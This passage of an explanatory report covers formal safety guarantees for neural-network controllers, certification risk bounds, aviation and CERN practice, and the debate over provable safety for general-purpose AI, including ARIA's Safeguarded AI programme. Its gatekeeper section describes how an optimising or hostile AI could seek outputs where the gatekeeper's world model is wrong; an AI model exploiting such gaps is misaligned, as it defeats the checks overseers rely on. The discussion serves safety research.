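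In simulations, the robot never violated its safety requirement. Preparing the shields took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. A robot would need to stay safe long enough to finish each update.

A probabilistic shield instead uses an MDP to calculate the lowest possible risk after each command and blocks commands whose risk is too high. Suppose each attempt to brake has a 1% chance of failing to reduce the car's speed. If the car accelerates at d = 6 and v = 2, it has to brake successfully three times in a row, so the risk of a collision is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If it keeps its speed and brakes from the next step on, the risk is only about 0.01%. A shield with a 1% limit would therefore block the acceleration but allow the car to keep its speed.

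A shield that limits the risk of each command can still allow a much higher risk over a whole journey. Suppose a controller repeatedly chooses a command with a 1% risk of an immediate collision, and each time it avoids one, it returns to a state where a risk-free command is available. The shield allows each of these choices, but after 100 of them the probability of a collision is about 63%. To limit the total risk, the shield has to track how much risk the controller has already taken.

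### Shields with a wrong model

Corsi and colleagues call their perfect safety rate unsurprising, since the shields are correct by construction. Their result tests the implementation and its speed, but not what happens when the real system differs from the model. Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*. Shielding is one of their eight categories, and they list limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

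The car example shows how much a small modelling error can matter. In each case below, the deterministic shield treats the car as being at d = 6 and v = 2, allows it to accelerate, and then makes it brake at every later step.

| What the model leaves out | What happens | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The car stops exactly at the wall | 0 |
| The brakes fail in 1% of steps | Any failure in the three braking steps causes a collision | About 3% |
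| Braking takes effect one step late | The car uses up its last 3 metres before it starts to slow down | 100% |
| The wall is actually 5 metres away | After accelerating, the car has 2 metres left but needs 3 | 100% |

A shield that intervenes as little as possible is especially vulnerable to such errors because it lets the controller reach the edge of the safe set. A controller that stays well inside the set may never expose these errors, so the same shield can appear reliable with one network and fail with another.

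Engineers can allow for known delays and sensor errors when constructing the shield, as they can in other closed-loop proofs. If the distance reading can be wrong by up to 1 metre, the shield lets the car accelerate from v = 2 only when the reading is at least 7 metres. Larger errors force the shield to override the network more often and may leave it with no safe command.

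## Estimating the remaining risk for certification

Before a safety-critical system enters service, a certification authority must judge whether its risk is low enough. The engineers may have a proof about the controller, a bound on its rounding error, perception tests and brake measurements, each covering a different gap between the model and the machine. They can combine these into one risk estimate by treating every remaining gap as an assumption that might fail.

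### Splitting the risk into two terms

Let V be the event that the full system violates its safety constraint during a trip, and A the event that all the proof's assumptions hold throughout the trip. A violation either happens on a trip where they all hold or on one where at least one fails, so

P(V) = P(V and A) + P(V and not A) ≤ P(V and A) + P(not A).

The risk of a violation is at most the probability of a violation while the proof's assumptions hold, plus the probability that the assumptions fail. A perfect proof reduces the first term to zero but does not change the second. For a controller synthesised from a probabilistic model, the first term is at most the violation probability calculated from that model. If that probability is 0.1% per trip and the assumptions fail on 1% of trips, the total risk is at most 1.1%. Replacing the controller with a perfectly proved one would only reduce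 this bound to 1%.

The bound can overstate the risk, because a system often stays safe when an assumption fails. If a car's brakes are too weak on 0.1% of trips, but only one in 50 of those trips requires hard braking, weak brakes cause a collision on at most 0.002% of trips. To use the lower figure, engineers need evidence about how the car behaves outside the conditions of the proof.

They also need a failure probability for each assumption, which published proofs seldom include. In their survey, Li and colleagues found that most assumptions are algebraic conditions, such as an upper limit on an error, and that only some express uncertainty. They recommend that researchers report random uncertainty in a structured way.

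### Why multiplying small probabilities misleads

Suppose a perfect proof shows that a car never hits the car in front, provided that four assumptions hold. The probabilities here are invented:

| Assumption | Probability that it fails during a trip |
|---|---|
| The distance estimate stays within its error bound | 0.001 |
| The brakes are as strong as in the model | 0.001 |
| The car in front brakes no harder than in the model | 0.0002 |
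| Commands take effect within the modelled delay | 0.0001 |

By the union bound, the chance that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, 0.0023, whether or not the failures are independent. The car therefore collides on at most about one trip in 435.

That is far too high, so the engineers widen the margins until the proof holds even if any one assumption fails. A collision now requires at least two assumptions to fail on the same trip. If the failures were independent, the engineers could multiply the probabilities for each pair and add up the results, which would give about 0.0000016, or one trip in 600,000.

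But suppose heavy snow falls on 1% of trips, and the first two assumptions fail only in snow, each with a probability of 10%. Each still fails on 0.1% of all trips, as in the table. If nothing else connects the failures, both occur on 10% × 10% = 1% of snowy trips, or one in 10,000 of all trips. This is 100 times the rate for independent failures, and separate records of each assumption would not reveal the difference.

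Other assumptions are true or false for the whole fleet. For example, if the inference engine pads images differently from the verifier, every car has the same defect. If engineers are 99% sure that the padding matches, the chance of at least one collision in n trips is at most 0.01 + 0.0023n under the original proof. The 0.01 does not grow with the number of trips because it measures the engineers' uncertainty about a fixed fact.

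### What failure-free testing can show

Testing the complete system covers both terms at once, since a test run can fail for any reason. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. Values of p for which this is below 5% are implausible, which gives a 95% upper bound of

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

Three thousand trips without a collision support a claim that the collision rate is at most one in 1,000 trips. The trips have to be representative of later use, and strictly speaking, a software update requires a new count.

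In civil aviation, the usual target for failures that could destroy an airliner is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 342 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and added that redundant software does not solve the problem, because showing that separately written versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

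Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) using Bayesian statistics. If engineers start with no opinion about the failure rate (a flat prior) and observe S hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another T hours is S/(S + T). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving 10,000 more is 50%.

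Testing assumptions separately is easier in one respect, because engineers can observe a weak brake or a large distance error without waiting for a crash. But if they use the union bound, keeping the total risk to 10⁻⁹ requires every assumption to fail less often than that. Testing each one to that level is as impractical as testing the whole system, unless engineers know of physical limits or have evidence that most of the failures are harmless.

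### Proofs and tests in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For the car, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The modelled car never hits the car in front | A closed-loop proof and an independently checked certificate | A bug in the description of the network or plant |
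| The car's computer runs the verified network | A rounding bound and tests on the actual hardware | A conversion error that affects only rare inputs |
| Distance errors stay within the bound | Recorded drives with known distances | Weather missing from the recordings |
| The brakes and delays match the model | Track tests and monitoring in service | Wear that develops after the tests |

Proofs and tests can compensate for each other's weaknesses. A proof covers rare inputs, such as the vertically converging encounters in which ACAS Xu failed about once in 21 million simulations. Tests on the real machine can reveal a false assumption that no verifier could detect.

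A Bayesian calculation shows how much the combination can help. Let θ be the engineers' confidence that the system is free of violations in its intended use, based on the proof and the evidence for its assumptions. If they are wrong, the system has some unknown violation rate λ per hour. After S hours without a violation, the probability of one in the next T hours is at most

((1 − θ)/θ) × the largest value of e^(−λS)(1 − e^(−λT)) for any λ.

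The second factor is the highest possible chance that a flawed system passes the test and then fails. Dividing by θ is valid because the chance of passing the test is at least θ.

If the engineers want to be 99% sure that the next 10,000 hours will pass without a violation, about 36,000 failure-free hours are enough when θ = 0.9. Without the proof, they would need 990,000 by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Even with the proof, a risk of 10⁻⁹ in the next hour is hard to reach, because after a million failure-free hours it still requires θ to be at least 0.997.

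One objection to this method is that nobody can measure θ. A long record of similar proofs on deployed machines would help, but none exists for neural networks. The tools' own record is not very reassuring, since eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 open-loop competition had incorrect results. Two experts could reasonably choose 90% and 99.7% for the same proof, and the required testing would differ by a factor of about 40.

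The two kinds of evidence may also share a mistake. If engineers test the controller in a simulator that uses the proof's equations of motion, an error in those equations affects both. If they judge the test results against the specification used in the proof, neither the proof nor the tests will reveal a hazard that the specification omits. And θ can only describe fixed facts, such as whether the compiler is correct. Gusts and worn brakes will eventually exceed almost any limit, so engineers have to add the risk from these separately.

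These objections are good reasons to distrust a single precise number, but weaker reasons to reject the safety case itself, because a reviewer can still challenge each assumption and ask for better evidence.

### What aviation authorities ask for

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper that serves as guidance for early applicants. EASA asks them to verify a network's robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. It describes formal methods as promising for this, but currently limited to small regions around particular inputs. It also suggests using solvers to find inputs that cause the network to make errors, which engineers can then add to the training data.

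EASA gives formal methods a larger role after training. Applicants must show that converting, optimising and implementing a network has not harmed the properties they verified. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods, but also mentions running the same test data through both versions of the network and comparing the results. If an applicant moves the network to different hardware, most evidence from the training stage remains valid, but the implementation objectives apply again. EASA also says that graphics processors need new guidance because of features such as non-deterministic pipelining.

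Another objective asks for a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error during development and its expected error in operation. EASA gives this formula as an example:

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ))/N)

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how complex a set of patterns this type of network can fit. Suppose d equals the number of weights and biases in one ACAS Xu network, 13,305. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is about 26 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1.7 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests large independent test sets instead. If a network of any size made no errors on a million independent test inputs, the 3/N rule would bound its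 error rate at 0.0003%. But this bound applies only to single inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set.

EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used formal methods to check the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of an industrial neural network. The network estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. In their final report of April 2023, they concluded that the tools need to scale better.

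Binding European rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft of the concept paper for comment, adding reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. In September, EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific aviation authorities a summary of the evidence it expects. The summary includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the safety assessment, but does not mention formal proofs. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify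 which tools and methods applicants should use to meet EASA's objectives.

The main international standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart, SAE International, are writing it. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). The working group's page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

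*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that the first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D. Aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where it would have minor effects, and E, where it would have none. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and EASA will not initially accept machine learning at those levels. The first edition and EASA's initial acceptance therefore both exclude controllers whose failure could crash an aircraft, although a proof would be most valuable for those controllers.

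The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications and is concerned that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed network. It wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error and sensitivity to input changes, then show that the deployed system meets them. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA report prepared by GE Aerospace, examines how to argue that a system at level A, the highest level, is safe, but it is research and does not approve a product.

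Public documents from these regulators and standards bodies do not identify any certified product that relies on a formal proof about its neural network. The closest documented case is a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that it meets the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and process, and test results, but they do not mention a proof. The network is at level D because it only gives advice, which the pilot can ignore. Manufacturers may have used unpublished proofs, but others have no public example to follow.

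### Cars, industrial plants and CERN

Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that three recent documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems that use machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on AI and functional safety. Recommending formal methods does not settle which property to prove or how closely the model must match the machine. IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industry, does not cover neural networks in safety systems.

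CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks for its accelerators and their supporting infrastructure. One network controls a cooling tower by imitating a slower controller that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem. An earlier CERN team verified selected properties of this network, including that it can produce a fan speed within a given range. Network verifiers prove claims about all inputs, so the team had to test the opposite claim, that the fan speed is outside the range for every input. A counterexample to that claim is an input that produces a speed within the range.

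Such a counterexample is easy to check, so the result does not depend on the verifier being sound. But the property is open-loop, so the result does not show whether the network will command that speed when the water is too hot. Meeting a requirement that the temperature never exceeds 60°C also depends on the tower, the weather and the network's later commands.

Fink and colleagues compare the methods CERN could use for such requirements and conclude that none covers every case. Barrier functions avoid the time limits of reachability calculations but are hard to construct for large nonlinear networks. General-purpose model checkers can find translation errors in the final code, but in CERN's experience they cannot handle deep networks or networks with many inputs.

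Writing the requirements is difficult too. In the recommended process, a safety engineer defines the hazard, a control engineer turns it into limits on physical quantities, and a specialist in formal methods translates those limits into a form the tool accepts. Fink and colleagues report that people from these fields often misunderstand each other, so the team may have to repeat the process several times. CERN has not yet applied the new functional-safety standards to its neural network projects and describes this as future work.

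Industrial plants can often avoid relying on a network for safety. A separate safety system, usually with its own sensors, shuts the plant down if a measurement crosses a limit. IEC 61511 grades such systems by their probability of failing when needed, and the third of its four levels requires a probability below one in 1,000. By the 3/N rule, about 3,000 successful trials would support that claim, which is far more practical than 3 billion flight hours.

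Suppose a cooling controller lets the temperature reach the limit once in ten years, and the safety system fails once in 1,000 such events. If the failures are independent, the plant overheats about once in 10,000 years. But if both systems read the same thermometer and it sticks at a low value, the controller will cool too little and the safety system will not shut the plant down.

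## The dispute over proofs for general-purpose AI

Each controller in the previous sections does one job, and a few equations can describe the part of the world that matters to it. A general-purpose AI system might write software, give medical advice and plan laboratory work. Some researchers want similar formal guarantees for these systems, but critics reply that nobody can model enough of the world for such proofs to protect people from the most serious risks.

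### Checking outputs instead of the network

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building guarantees from three components. A world model predicts how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. In the car-following example, these components are the equations of motion, the minimum gap and the reachability tool.

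The largest AI models have far too many weights for the methods that work on ACAS Xu, but the verifier can check each output instead. For example, if an AI system proposes a schedule for the generators on a power grid, a separate program, the gatekeeper, accepts it only if there is a proof that no line in the grid model overloads. Otherwise a simpler backup controller runs the grid. The gatekeeper works like a shield, and nobody has to understand how the AI found the schedule. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that in some areas a world model will be easier to understand than the AI system itself, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

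Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further by proposing hardware that would run a program only with a proof that it meets the required specification. They expect most of these programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would convert them into code that is easier to verify. DNA synthesis machines and drones would also need a proof of safety before they could operate. As with Marabou's certificates, a small checker would let people accept proofs from a source they distrust. One checker for general mathematics has 300 lines of code.

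Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving safety is probably the only way to control artificial general intelligence. Any computer has finitely many states, so by Gödel's completeness theorem, they reason, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a hostile AI might find the violation. Their reasoning holds for a computer that engineers have described completely, since an exhaustive search could in principle settle whether the property holds. For a machine in the physical world, a missing proof shows only that the property fails in some situation the description allows, which may never occur. And a proof rules out violations only where the description is true.

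### Proofs about symbols and claims about machines

Critics object that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about a drone applies only to a model of the drone. They point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal errors, but this did not cover the landing itself or hardware faults such as a bad transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 40%.

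Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. They also want the guarantee to reflect the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guaranteed probability falls with each step, as it does for approximate probabilistic simulations. For a gatekeeper that checks 10,000 outputs a day with an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99% for one day but only about 2.6% for a year.

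More seriously, ε may depend on the AI. A system that searches for outputs the gatekeeper will accept may settle on those where the model is wrong, just as a search for the best policy favours actions whose success the samples overestimate. A hostile system would look for such errors deliberately. An error rate measured on ordinary outputs could therefore be far too low. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise a similar danger for specifications, which may stop matching what people want once a capable system optimises for them.

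*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Deriving a useful model of a power station or a human body from those theories seems harder, and they admit it would take an immense amount of computation.

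### People, biology and starting conditions

Critics also argue that the most worrying AI risks involve people and other living things, which nobody can model faithfully. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier might have to predict its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because the effect of a chatbot's answer depends on who reads it and where they repeat it.

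Proponents can avoid some of this difficulty by proving less. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine only has to reject orders that match part of a sequence on a fixed list, engineers can verify how the software compares text without modelling a human body. The proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

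But the same paper proposes an AI system that could verify, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The critics' objection is much stronger here, because the system would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, which nobody can yet build. The two sides are often arguing about different claims. The narrow one looks achievable, but it leaves much of the danger in place, including some that the broad one would cover.

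Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour by allowing for a set of possible actions, as driving proofs can do for pedestrians. Suppose an AI is about to restart a pump while a technician is on site. The model can include everywhere the technician could have walked to, and the gatekeeper then allows the restart only if the pump room is locked and empty. This works because walls and walking speed limit what the technician can do, but nothing comparable limits what a person can do with information. If the model allows a chatbot's user to do anything with an answer, the gatekeeper would have to block almost every useful answer. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would take a very detailed world model.

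They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably could threaten humanity only in a world predictable enough to model. This is a fair reply to the claim that accurate models are impossible in principle. However, a safety proof has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might approve, including its side effects, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can adjust it along the way.

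Even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Critics therefore doubt that anyone will soon have the measurements to simulate a whole person. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote and suggest inferring the missing facts from data while allowing cautiously for uncertainty.

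Closed-loop proofs cover whole sets of starting states, so they do not always need exact measurements. But small errors can grow. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a useful prediction by only about ten days. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This helps if engineers can measure the state again at each renewal, as they can on a power grid, but it helps much less with a drug whose side effects appear years later.

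### Matching the proof to the machine

Anyone can check a mathematical proof, but it is harder to check that the proof describes a particular physical machine. A DNA synthesiser might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot even see the computer running it. Critics therefore expect guarantees about physical systems to require continuous inspections, which AI companies may refuse.

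Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is tamper-resistant hardware that detects interference and erases its cryptographic keys. A chip could also use such a key to sign a statement of which program it is running, which a remote user could check against the program in the proof. The user would still have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Tegmark and Omohundro list it as an open problem to prove that sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and another to bound the error from using a mathematical model in place of hardware. They also warn that attackers could trigger the protection to disable a device.

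Dalrymple and colleagues compare safety proofs to arms control, where some nuclear treaties succeeded partly because countries could verify each other's activities. The comparison also supports the critics, because that verification relied heavily on inspectors visiting physical sites.

### What cheaper proofs change

The labor that proofs require used to be one of the strongest objections. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years (Ammann, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, 2026). Since then, AI has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026) and written more than three million lines of proof for the messaging app Signal's core cryptography (Kohli and Chaudhuri, *Formal Verification of Signal's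 Protocol with Gemini*, 2026).

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would make such proofs routine, which now looks largely right for software. Critics also expected AI to help with proofs, but they thought it would take superintelligence to help much against the most serious threats, because writing the models and specifications is harder than proving things about them. The new results do not refute that view, since they are about programs, whose possible behaviour engineers can define exactly.

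In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that the definitions, the underlying models and the proof software still need careful human review. Because a proof covers every case, a mistake in any of these can make it worthless. Keles would name the specific properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". For example, a gatekeeper that never labels anything harmful trivially satisfies the rule "never approve an output labelled harmful". When proofs took years, reviewers had more reason to expect that the property was worth proving, but AI can now prove trivial properties in bulk.

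AI could also draft specifications and world models, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two proposed specifications disagree. But these drafts are harder to check than proofs, because finding an error in a model of the immune system, for example, takes experiments. Making proofs easier to produce therefore reduces risk much less when the risk comes mainly from false assumptions.

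### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on these ideas in mid-2024, with a budget of £59 million and Dalrymple as programme director. The original plan was to build a gatekeeper AI and apply it to problems such as balancing energy networks and designing clinical trials. An archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page stated that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began preparing applications in April 2025.

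ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In November 2025 it stopped an £18 million project to develop the machine-learning part of the system. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies were likely to develop many of the same capabilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It then replaced the planned second phase of applications to physical systems with work on cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish.

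Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also concluded that it could no longer assume high-risk AI would stay out of public hands. This weakens the case for gatekeepers as a general defence, because a gatekeeper offers no protection against a model that somebody runs without one.

None of these reasons is that the modelling failed, so the change of plan is not strong evidence for the critics. But the programme has also dropped the large test that could have answered them. On the physical side, ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The team is still building and testing its tools with industrial partners, and the page reports no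 safety guarantee for a deployed physical system.

The theory teams are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed at least half of the 22 theory projects as active. ARIA has also put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software that contains AI agents and code used on millions of Android devices. In its call for these projects, ARIA planned eight-week sprints, with an independent team attacking the results of each.

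Ammann, now programme director, accepts that trust increasingly rests on specifications and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system is still hard. The revised thesis also lists as unsolved the problem of showing an outsider that a proof applies to the system in question. Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.
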